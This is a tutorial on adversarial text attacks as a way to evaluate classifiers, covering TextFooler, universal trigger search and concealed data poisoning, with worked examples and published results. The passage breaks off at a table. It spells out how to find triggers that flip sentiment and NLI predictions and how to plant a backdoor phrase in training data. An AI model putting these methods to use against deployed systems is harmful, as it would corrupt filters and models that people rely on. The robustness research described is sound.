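# Adversarial text attacks as a way to evaluate classifiers, with TextAttack and OpenAttack

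## What an adversarial text attack is and what it measures

An adversarial text attack alters a text so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still label it correctly. Spammers were doing this to email filters twenty years ago. Researchers now use these attacks to test classifiers. They attack a trained classifier on hundreds or thousands of texts and report how much of its accuracy remains. Two open-source Python toolkits from 2020, TextAttack and OpenAttack, package the published attacks so that anyone can run such a test with a few lines of code.

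A text classifier takes in text and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. A sentiment classifier for film reviews typically has two labels, positive and negative, whose scores add up to one, like probabilities. The label with the highest score is the prediction. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with a score of 99 percent. An attack called TextFooler then replaced "Perfect" with the synonym "Spotless", and the classifier labelled the new sentence negative, with a score of 100 percent. Both sentences are plainly praise, and a user could not have told from either score that the prediction was fragile.

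### The definition

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, give a definition that fits most of the field. Let F be the classifier under attack, which the literature calls the victim model, and let F(x) be the label it predicts for a text x. Take a text whose correct label is y. An altered text x' is an adversarial example when

- F(x) = y, so the victim model was right to begin with;
- the correct label of x' is still y;
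- F(x') ≠ y.

The change from x to x' is the perturbation, and it should be small.

A program can check F(x) and F(x') by running the victim model, but it cannot look up the correct label of x', because x' is a new text that nobody has labelled. Some papers leave out of the formula the condition that the correct label stays the same. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022), a paper on detecting attacks, requires only that the predicted label of x' differ from the predicted label of x. Taken literally, that would count changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" as a successful attack, even though the classifier should change its answer. An altered text is valid if a human reader would still give it the original label, and researchers disagree about how many published adversarial examples are valid.

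### Why text is not like images

Much of the modern work on adversarial examples began with images, and image attacks show why text needed its own methods. An image is a grid of numbers. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of its error with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which a tiny change increases the error most, and then adjust all the pixels at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a common rule that limits the largest entry of the perturbation η, ||η||∞ ≤ ε, so that no pixel changes by more than ε. If ε is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person and its correct label cannot have changed, so the attacker needs little further checking that the example is valid.

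Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between "perfect" and "spotless". A classifier converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for that vector. But if the attacker uses the gradient to adjust the vector slightly, the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. A text attack therefore has to choose among whole replacements, and the gradient can at best help decide which ones to try.

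The other difficulty is measuring the distance between texts. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes the usual aim as finding the x' closest to x that gets a different label, but notes that there is no clear measure of how far apart two sentences are. Counting changed words doesn't work, because inserting "not" changes one word and can reverse a review, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Text attacks are therefore held to a different standard from image attacks. As *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) observes, they are typically meant to preserve meaning, even when a reader can see that the wording has changed.

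### What the attacker sees, changes and wants

Zeng and colleagues sort attacks by how much access they have to the victim model. A gradient-based attack, also called a white-box attack, has full access to the victim model and uses its internals to pick the next change. A score-based attack can only submit texts and read the score for each label. If a candidate word lowers the positive score from 99 to 80 percent, for example, the attack can keep that word and look for another. A decision-based attack sees only the predicted label, so it gets no sign of progress until the label changes. A blind attack never calls the victim model. VIPER, for example, replaces characters with others that look similar. Score-based, decision-based and blind attacks all count as black-box. Each call to the victim model is a query, and testers often set a query budget, which caps the number of queries per text.

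A "blind" attacker still knows something about the system. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field from the security side, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that every attacker knows at least what task the system performs and has some idea of which features it uses, since otherwise there would be no reason to expect any given change to matter. They also recommend assuming full access when evaluating the worst case. A developer testing an in-house model already has that access, while a spammer probing somebody else's filter may get only a yes or no.

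Attacks also differ in the level at which they edit. Character-level attacks insert, delete, swap or substitute letters, as in the spammer's "vi@gra". They can be very effective, but *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) notes that a spell-checker easily detects them. Word-level attacks mostly substitute synonyms or near-synonyms, though some add or delete words. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the whole text or add a distracting sentence to it. A few attacks mix levels. TextBugger, for example, can either misspell a word or replace it.

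A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels. If a classifier sorts news into sports, business, world news and technology, an untargeted attack on a sports story succeeds if the classifier assigns any of the other three labels, but an attack targeted at business succeeds only if it assigns business. Usage varies between fields, and Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples and "error-specific" for attacks that aim at one label.

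### Two measures of a run

Ordinary test accuracy is the share of held-out texts that a classifier labels correctly. In an attack run the tester first finds those texts, then lets the attack loose on each of them and skips the ones that the victim model already gets wrong. Suppose there are N texts, the victim model is right about C of them, and the attack turns S of those C into errors. Then

- accuracy = C / N
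- attack success rate = S / C
- accuracy under attack = (C − S) / N

and it follows that accuracy under attack = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, reports the results of an attack on 200 texts. The victim model originally labelled 157 correctly, an accuracy of 78.5 percent. The attack changed the model's prediction on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5 percent. The model still labelled the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5 percent. The texts averaged about 19 words, and the attack changed 15.5 percent of the words, or roughly three per text.

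The success rate excludes texts that the victim model misclassifies without an attack. If one classifier gets 60 percent of texts right and another gets 90 percent right, and an attack flips half of the correct answers in each case, the success rate is 50 percent for both. Accuracy under attack, however, is 30 percent for the first and 45 percent for the second. When a study attacks only texts that the victim model already classifies correctly, as Zeng and colleagues did, the success rate is the natural figure to report, but a reader also needs the ordinary accuracy to calculate accuracy under attack.

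Ordinary accuracy is an average over texts that arrive more or less by chance, so it is a sensible guide when nobody has a stake in the result. An opponent, however, will search for difficult texts. The relevant measure is then the share of texts that the classifier gets right under every permitted rewording, which can be close to zero even when test accuracy is excellent. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on this share, because the attack tries only some of the permitted rewordings.

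### The usual data and victims

Five datasets and two kinds of victim model appear repeatedly. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text token by token and keeps a memory of what it has read. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates every token to the others in the text. Its developers trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, and users then fine-tune it for a particular task. The table describes the datasets and gives the attack success rate Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler, with the share of words changed in brackets. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset except IMDB, where they used 100 because some of the attacks they compared took over four days to process 1,000.

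| Dataset | Texts | Labels | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Positive, negative | 98.8% (14.2%) | 94.8% (16.9%) |
| MR | Sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Positive, negative | 97.4% (13.6%) | 88.7% (18.7%) |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, often hundreds of words long | Positive, negative | 100% (2.4%) | 100% (7.2%) |
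| AG News | Short news items | Four topics | 95.3% (17.2%) | 79.5% (23.5%) |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | not given | 96.3% (7.2%) |

BERT resisted the attack somewhat better than the LSTM on SST-2, MR and AG News, but not by enough to be reassuring. The attack succeeded on every IMDB review while changing only a small share of the words, possibly because longer texts give it more places to try. AG News predictions were the hardest to flip, and successful attacks on BERT changed nearly a quarter of the words, which may be too many to count as a small change.

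Accuracy under attack depends at least as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of victim model, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. Morris and colleagues also trained an LSTM on 3,000 examples from SST-2, where it reached 77.30 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64.57 percent under HotFlip, a gradient-based attack used here to swap words, to 23.46 percent under DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and to 2.23 percent under TextFooler.

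### How attacks became a form of evaluation

Biggio and Roli trace this field to work on spam in 2004. They call it a misconception that it started in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' work on images made adversarial examples famous. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the data arise independently of the data miner's actions. Spammers had already broken that assumption by inserting innocent words and splitting suspicious ones with punctuation to fool filters, so the email that a filter received depended partly on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the adversary changes a malicious message x into x', with a cost for each feature altered. The adversary gives up if the total cost exceeds the value of getting through, because a spammer gains nothing from an email so heavily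 disguised that it no longer sells the product. Text attacks must preserve meaning for much the same reason.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the right source of word counts, fewer than 150 of them were enough against either filter, without any feedback from it. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30.

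Lowd and Meek also found that the more accurate of their filters had a weakness that its accuracy did not show. Their maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, let through 31 percent less spam than their naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. But the most innocent-looking feature in the maximum entropy filter supplied 63 percent of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, against 13 percent for naive Bayes. They complained that most evaluations of spam filters at the time ignored the adversary. Biggio and Roli later made the point more generally with two hypothetical classifiers, where choosing on test accuracy alone would favor the one that performs worse under stronger attacks.

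In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) invented an adversary to find out what models had learned, whereas spam filters had faced real ones. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The best system scored 84.7 on F1, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the true one, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that much of the system's success came from matching keywords. To test this, they altered the question, combined it with a fake answer to make a statement, had crowdworkers fix the grammar, and added the statement to the end of the paragraph. For example, one question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence about a "Quarterback Jeff Dean" in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

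Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the attack could add ten-word strings of gibberish, the average for four models fell to 6.7. Jia and Liang also tested people on the grammatical version, and their score dropped from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop arose because the attack picked the worst of up to five versions of each question, and people make occasional slips on any version. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points. Jia and Liang called the models' fault overstability, because the models did not respond to changes that mattered. The "spotless" example shows the opposite fault, oversensitivity to a change that does not matter.

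Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first adversarial attack on deep networks for text, and many others followed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for fixed phrases that mislead a model on any input. They presented evaluation as an already established use of attacks, alongside the security concern. The attacks were hard to compare because each had its own code repository, often with its own choice of victim models and test samples. Morris and colleagues complained that publications left out small details, which made exact replication difficult. A survey from May 2020, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, listed several standard toolboxes for attacking image models and found none for text.

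TextAttack and OpenAttack were meant to fill that gap, and the first reruns showed the need for them, because some success rates differed greatly from the published ones. BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words, had a reported success rate of 73.2 percent against an LSTM on IMDB. Morris and colleagues got 88.8 percent, and they had expected a higher figure than the reported one because their LSTM used different word vectors. For an attack based on a genetic algorithm, they got 73.0 percent on the same dataset, compared with a reported 97.0 percent, using a faster version with stricter checks on the language.

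## Trigger phrases that make a sentiment classifier predict positive

A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a classifier towards a chosen label, whatever text it is added to. Wallace and colleagues found the best-known examples by attacking a sentiment classifier, an LSTM trained on SST-2. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of every negative review cut accuracy on those reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent, which means the classifier labelled 76.4 percent of them positive. Another trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", pushed predictions towards negative and cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent.

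These drops correspond to attack success rates of about 73 and 66 percent if the triggers corrected none of the classifier's earlier mistakes, which is likely because they push towards the wrong label. TextFooler did better against an LSTM on the same dataset, but it runs a new search for each text and queries the victim model throughout, whereas Wallace and colleagues fixed their triggers on a separate development set before trying them on the test reviews. Finding a trigger requires full access to a model's gradients, but anyone who has seen the phrase can paste it into a review without any access to the model.

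### How the search finds a trigger

The attacker picks a target label ỹ, in this case positive, and gathers reviews x with a different correct label. The aim is to find the trigger t that makes the classifier most confident in the target label, on average, over all of them:

minimise over t: E_x [ −log p(ỹ | t; x) ]

Here "t; x" is the trigger followed by the review, p is the score that the classifier gives to the target label, and E_x is the average over reviews. −log p is the cross-entropy loss, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Developers train a classifier by adjusting the model to lower this loss for the correct label, while the attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the trigger to lower the loss for the wrong label.

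Trying every trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, there are more than three trillion three-word sequences. Wallace and colleagues therefore borrowed a shortcut from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, an attack that originally edited characters. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item moved one classifier from 57 percent confidence in world news to 95 percent confidence in science and technology. To find such an edit by brute force, an attacker would have to run the classifier once for every possible character at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran it forwards once and backwards once, which gives the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input. They then estimated the effect of replacing token a with token b as

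change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two tokens in the input vector, which has a one for the token present and zeros for all the others. For a word with embedding e, this is the same as (e′ − e) · g, where e′ is the embedding of the replacement and g is the gradient at e. Mathematically, it is a first-order Taylor approximation: it treats the loss as a flat slope and calculates how far a given step goes downhill.

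The search for a sentiment trigger then runs as follows.

1. Start with "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of negative reviews.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss for "positive" at each of the three trigger words. Average each gradient over the batch, because the same trigger has to work on every review.
3. For each position, calculate (e′ − e) · g for every permitted word in the vocabulary and list the 20 words with the lowest values.
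4. Working from left to right, try each listed word in its position, measure the actual loss on the batch, and keep the best.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Step 4 is a beam search, which keeps several of the best partial triggers, and the number kept is the beam size. Wallace and colleagues used a beam size of one for sentiment, which makes the search greedy, because they found that wider beams gave little or no improvement on classification. Trying more candidate words at each position helped a great deal. They also ran the search from several random starting points and ended with similar losses each time, so the classifier had many effective triggers, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" was the one this search found.

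### One replacement worked out

Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions instead of the usual hundreds. The search is considering the first word of "the the the", whose embedding is e = (0.2, 0.1), and the average gradient there is g = (−2, 1). The loss therefore falls when the first coordinate rises or the second one falls. With three made-up candidate embeddings, the estimates are:

| Candidate | e′ | e′ − e | (e′ − e) · g |
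|---|---|---|---|
| comedy | (0.9, 0.0) | (0.7, −0.1) | −1.4 − 0.1 = −1.5 |
| blutarsky | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | −1.6 + 0.4 = −1.2 |
| soggy | (−0.4, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.2) | 1.2 + 0.2 = +1.4 |

If the average loss with "the the the" is 2.0, the approximation predicts 0.5 with "comedy", 0.8 with "blutarsky" and 3.4 with "soggy". These predictions can be inaccurate because the real loss is curved and the jump from one word to another can be long. The search therefore drops "soggy" and runs the classifier with each of the other two words to measure the real loss. Suppose the measured losses are 1.3 for "comedy" and 1.1 for "blutarsky". The search keeps "blutarsky", although the approximation ranked it second, and moves on to the next position.

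### Why sentiment words are off limits

Ebrahimi and colleagues had warned that word-level edits easily change what a text means. To avoid this, they allowed a swap only if the two words had very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words. Under those rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples on SST with one or two swaps, or 2 percent of the test sentences the classifier had labeled correctly.

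A trigger avoids most of this difficulty because it only adds words to the review. However, the added words could themselves express an opinion. Without a restriction, the search would return words like "amazing" for negative reviews. "Amazing amazing amazing" followed by a complaint is at best a mixed review, so its correct label is no longer clear. Wallace and colleagues therefore did not allow the trigger to contain any word from a published list of sentiment words.

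In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues show what happens without an effective ban on sentiment words. They wanted triggers that read like English, so they kept word sequences that matched common grammatical patterns and penalised phrases that the language model GPT-2 found improbable. They report classifier accuracies as low as 4 percent on positive reviews and 12 percent on negative ones. But their example triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. A reader who sees the first phrase in front of a favourable review may well conclude that the reviewer hated the film, or was being sarcastic about those who did. The researchers did not ask anyone whether such a review should still be labelled positive.

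Their simple baselines show that finding an effective trigger takes hardly any skill when insults are allowed. Without a trigger, their classifier got 91.0 percent of positive reviews right. The hand-written trigger "bad bad bad" cut that to 37.8 percent, and "pointless sooooo lifeless", which they found by random sampling, cut it to 11.3 percent. The gradient search did only slightly better, finding "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut it to 8.6 percent.

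Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, ran a similar comparison but excluded words on a sentiment list. The best of 256 random three-word sequences reduced their LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews to 49.2 percent, while the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues reduced it to 18.9 percent. On negative reviews the figures were 32.8 and 9.1 percent. The two studies used different classifiers, so their numbers can't be compared exactly, but the gradient search improved on random sequences by far more when the listed sentiment words were excluded.

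Even so, filtering with a word list can miss words that express sentiment. The gradient trigger that left accuracy at 9.1 percent in Song and colleagues' rerun was "vividly riveting soar", which reads as praise. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) also reports removing sentiment words, yet one of its triggers is "useless endurance useless". The trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" doesn't judge the film under review, since "comedy" names a genre and Blutarsky is a character in the 1978 film *Animal House*. The low accuracies from the other triggers probably reflect both real errors and reasonable responses to the added opinions, and the studies give no way of separating the two.

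*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) found the same fault in triggers for fact-checking models, which decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. One trigger that turned "supports" into "refutes" was the word "none". *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which includes the study as a chapter, explains that putting "none" in front of a supported claim can produce a claim that the evidence does refute. Atanasova and colleagues therefore made the search minimise both the loss for the wrong label and the loss of a second model, which judged whether the altered claim still followed from the original. They then had GPT-2 write new claims containing the triggers. The fact-checking model did 23.8 percent worse on these than on the original claims. This method addresses meaning directly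 instead of banning words, but it depends on a second model that may have its own weaknesses.

### Longer triggers and other models

Longer triggers usually lower accuracy more but are easier to notice. In the attack on positive reviews, Wallace and colleagues reduced accuracy to 46 percent with one word and 13 percent with ten. A longer trigger sometimes works less well, because the search does not always find the best trigger of a given length. When Song and colleagues reran the search on positive reviews, accuracy was 10.7 percent with five words but 15.5 percent with eight.

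ELMo, a language model that computes word embeddings from context, builds them from characters instead of storing a fixed embedding for each word. Wallace and colleagues therefore attacked an ELMo-based classifier by searching over characters, and prepended a made-up four-character word to the reviews. The string "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1 to 51.5 percent, and "m&s~" cut accuracy on negative ones from 90.1 to 52.2 percent. Neither string expresses any sentiment, so the classifier was clearly at fault. But these strings reduced accuracy less than three ordinary words did against the word-level model, and a filter for odd punctuation would catch both.

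An attacker who lacks access to a victim model can search for a trigger on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Song and colleagues tested this with triggers they had designed to look more natural. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they used triggers found on one model against another.

| Found on | Used on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
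| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

BERT had labelled 92.9 percent of positive and 91.2 percent of negative reviews correctly. The transferred triggers therefore reduced its accuracy to about 79 percent on positive reviews and 40 percent on negative ones. An attacker without access to the model would be quite successful at passing bad reviews off as good, but would achieve little in the opposite direction. A developer who tested only one direction could easily misjudge how vulnerable BERT is.

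Wallace and colleagues found that a trigger can fit one model too closely. They attacked reading comprehension models on SQuAD by adding a string to each paragraph that was meant to force a fixed answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions. A string found on the BiDAF model worked on 46.7 percent of "where" questions for that model but only 5.9 percent for an ELMo-based version. To make the trigger transfer better, they searched on two BiDAF models at once, and the new string worked on 30.7 percent for the ELMo version. They then queried the ELMo version to choose which tokens to remove from the string, which raised the rate to 51.3 percent. Triggers can also transfer between sizes of the same model. A six-token string made the smallest GPT-2 produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and a version about three times larger did so in 58 of 100.

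### "Nobody" and the biases of a dataset

Because a universal trigger works on many inputs, it can reveal a general pattern in the classifier's predictions, whereas an attack on one text may only exploit a quirk of that text. The clearest example comes from SNLI, a dataset for predicting whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for single words to add before the hypothesis, using the combined gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. They kept a third model, a version of DA that used ELMo, out of the search. The table gives the accuracy on pairs with each correct label.

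| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

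With "nobody" added to the front, DA classified 99.43 percent of the entailed hypotheses as contradictions. With "championship" instead, it classified 98.4 percent of them as neutral. The model that wasn't used to search for the triggers did nearly as badly on entailment as the other two.

Wallace and colleagues traced this to how the words are distributed in SNLI. They measured the association between a word and a label with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

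PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

PMI is zero if the word occurs with the label exactly as often as chance would predict, and it is higher the more often they occur together. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their PMI with contradiction, and "nobody" came first. "Cats", "sleeping" and "nothing", which were also triggers for contradiction, all ranked above the 99.9th percentile. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the gradient search and used words with the highest PMI for contradiction as triggers. On entailed pairs, "no" reduced DA's accuracy to 2.26 percent, "tv" to 1.45 percent and "naked" to 3.77 percent. This is good evidence that the models had learned to associate certain words with a label instead of comparing the two sentences. Earlier work cited by Singla and colleagues had found that a model could reach 67 percent accuracy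 on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, although the question cannot be answered properly without the premise.

However, some of the fall in accuracy on entailment may be legitimate. "Nobody" is a negation, and a reader trying to make sense of "nobody a man is outdoors" might reasonably decide that it contradicts a premise about a man outdoors. More generally, a premise that entails a hypothesis rarely entails the hypothesis plus something unrelated. One of Song and colleagues' triggers, "a man stabbed his son", cut accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.8 to 0.03 percent. But a premise about children playing football does not entail that a man stabbed his son, so a model is right to stop predicting entailment. Random five-word sequences also brought the accuracy down to zero. "Tv" and "naked" are better evidence of bias than the near-zero accuracies, because adding one stray noun or adjective gives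 a model little reason to predict a contradiction in particular.

The triggers were much less effective on contradictions, where the five best words lowered ESIM's accuracy by an average of 8 points and the other models' by 18 to 19. Wallace and colleagues suspected that another bias was the reason. Models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise, and a fixed trigger cannot add words that match every premise.

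They did not analyze the sentiment triggers in the same way, so it is less clear why "blutarsky" and "fiennes" work. A plausible explanation is that the training set is small (6,920 sentences in Song and colleagues' version), so a name can become strongly associated with a label through the few reviews that mention it. "Gaghan", a film director's surname, appears in one of Singla and colleagues' triggers for positive predictions, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

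### Triggers that read more like English

"Zoning tapping fiennes" would be easy to filter out. Song and colleagues calculated that its words occur 14 times on average in the training data, compared with about 6,700 for the words of an ordinary SST review. They wanted to know whether a less conspicuous trigger could be effective.

Song and colleagues produced whole phrases with a text generator trained on a large collection of English, instead of choosing words one at a time. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the noise vector, into a phrase. Song and colleagues computed how the classifier's loss changed with the noise vector, and moved the vector step by step in the direction that caused more errors. If a step took the vector too far from its starting point, they moved it back, because the generator produces gibberish from inputs unlike those used in its training. They ran 1,000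 steps from each of 256 starting points. To select a phrase that caused many errors and was reasonably fluent, they added the classifier's remaining accuracy to 0.05 times the phrase's average loss under GPT-2 and chose the phrase with the lowest total.

On negative reviews, the natural trigger "combined energy efficiency" cut accuracy from 82.57 to 19.96 percent. Without the gradient, the best of 256 random phrases from the same generator only cut it to 66.78 percent, so fluent but irrelevant text alone does not cause such a large drop. The natural triggers were less effective than the less readable ones. "Vividly riveting soar" cut accuracy on negative reviews to 9.10 percent, and on positive reviews "drown soggy timeout" left 18.92 percent, compared with 43.01 percent for the natural trigger "but neither the". Natural triggers of eight words were more effective but read more strangely.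 For example, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" cut accuracy on negative reviews to 8.55 percent.

Song and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare the triggers. Shown one of each kind, 77.8 percent chose the new trigger as more natural and 10.9 percent chose the older kind. When the triggers were attached to real texts, the split was 61.2 to 21.7 percent. They also showed workers single texts and asked whether each was natural:

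| Text shown | Judged natural |
|---|---|
| Original text without a trigger | 83.1% |
| Text with a trigger from Song and colleagues | 44.3% |
| Text with a trigger from the method of Wallace and colleagues | 22.8% |

A reader therefore still notices something wrong about half the time. The workers judged only whether the texts sounded natural, not whether the altered reviews were positive or negative. Their ratings show that these triggers would be harder to spot, but not that the reviews kept their original labels. "Combined energy efficiency" seems unlikely to change a review's label because it doesn't express an opinion about a film. "But neither the" may change the label, since it begins a negative sentence when placed in front of a review.

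### Searching without the data or without the gradient

The attacks so far need sample texts from the task as well as the model. For SST, Singla and colleagues say they need 900 real reviews, which an outsider might not have in a suitable form. Their method, MINIMAL, uses the model to generate substitutes for these texts. It starts with a string of "the" and repeatedly swaps words, again using the first-order approximation, until the classifier is as confident as possible of one label. For the positive label, this gives strings such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall", which Singla and colleagues call a class impression. They generated 300 of them by varying the length and the starting words, then ran the usual trigger search on these strings instead of real reviews.

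Triggers found without data worked almost as well as those found with real reviews. They lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6 to 9.6 percent, the same as with real reviews, and on negative reviews from 80.3 to 8.1 percent, compared with 7.9 percent. The trigger for negative reviews was "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan". The triggers also lowered the accuracy of an ELMo-based classifier from about 86 percent to 32 percent on positive reviews and 35 percent on negative ones. Keeping the training data secret is evidently little defence if the model is available. Singla and colleagues motivate their work with a Google service that returns only sentiment scores, but their method computes gradients, which such a service does not provide.

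*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Its target is Jev, a commercial model that takes a document and a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer. The attack searches for short suffixes that make Jev answer no when the correct answer is yes. It keeps the 16 best suffixes found so far, makes 64 new ones by inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing words, and scores each by the average probability of "no" over ten documents. It then selects the best 16 again. Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds, so the search can make thousands of queries.

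One suffix per dataset changed the answer on 43 percent of documents not used in the search, ranging from 10 percent on AG News to 67 percent on patents, while a neutral note changed none. Liu and colleagues banned words that name the subject of the question, which they say keeps the correct answer unchanged by construction. For a question about sport, the suffix could not contain "sport", "team" or "league". But as with the ban on sentiment words, a word list cannot rule out every suffix of up to 32 tokens that bears on the question.

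Wallace and colleagues had suggested looking for triggers that work across tasks, and Liu and colleagues found one. They searched for a suffix using scientific papers and a question about computer science, then tested it on five other datasets with different questions, such as whether a news item was about sport. It changed 90 to 100 percent of the answers without any further search. An ordinary sentiment classifier has only one task, so an attack on it cannot transfer across tasks, but one model like Jev may serve many applications. The attack always pushed towards "no", which may explain some of the transfer, because a suffix that makes the model more likely to answer "no" in general would work whatever the question.

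### Triggers planted in the training data

All these attacks look for weaknesses that a finished model already has. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can instead create a weakness to a chosen phrase. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) did this with "James Bond: No Time to Die" by adding 50 examples to a sentiment training set of 67,439. When the examples were negative sentences about the film labeled positive, the trained model classified every negative test sentence containing the title as positive. A developer could find those examples by searching for the title, so they also used gradients to write poison examples that shared no tokens with it, such as "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time". These worked on 49 percent of the test sentences. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 94.8 to 94.7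 percent, so a normal test would not have raised suspicion. A later paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), planted "James Bond" in models trained to follow instructions. A search like the one that produced "comedy comedy blutarsky" could easily miss a planted phrase, because it stops at any phrase that works well and a model can have many of those.

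## How an attack searches for edits to a single text

TextFooler and most other word-level attacks run a new search for each text, looking for a few edits that make the victim model mislabel it. To find a universal trigger, an attacker instead searches over many texts at once, and can then add the trigger to any of them. Because edits to a single text have to work only on that text, they can be much less conspicuous than a trigger like "comedy comedy blutarsky".

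There are far too many possible edits to try them all. If a text has W words and each has T permitted substitutes, the attacker can keep each word or replace it in T ways, which gives (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method*. A twenty-word text with ten substitutes for each word has 11^20 (about 6.7 × 10^20) versions, including the original. A classifier that answered a thousand queries a second would need about 21 billion years to label them.

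*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) divides the attacker's problem into two steps. The attacker first chooses which substitutes to allow for each word, then searches the combinations for one that changes the predicted label. Because attacks differ in both steps, it is easy to credit an improvement to the wrong one.

### TextFooler step by step

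Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler as a simple baseline. It needs the victim model's scores but not its gradients. It ranks the words of a text by how much the prediction depends on them, then replaces them in that order until the label changes.

To measure the importance of a word w in a text X with correct label Y, TextFooler deletes the word and queries the victim model again. Let F_Y(X) be the score for label Y and let X∖w be the text without w. Then

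- I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w), if the predicted label is still Y;
- I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)], if the predicted label changes to Z.

The second case adds a bonus for words whose deletion changes the label. With only two labels whose scores add up to one, the two brackets are equal, so the bonus doubles the word's importance.

Take the review "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful", and suppose that a sentiment classifier gives it a positive score of 0.90. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting one word at a time gives:

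| Word deleted | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
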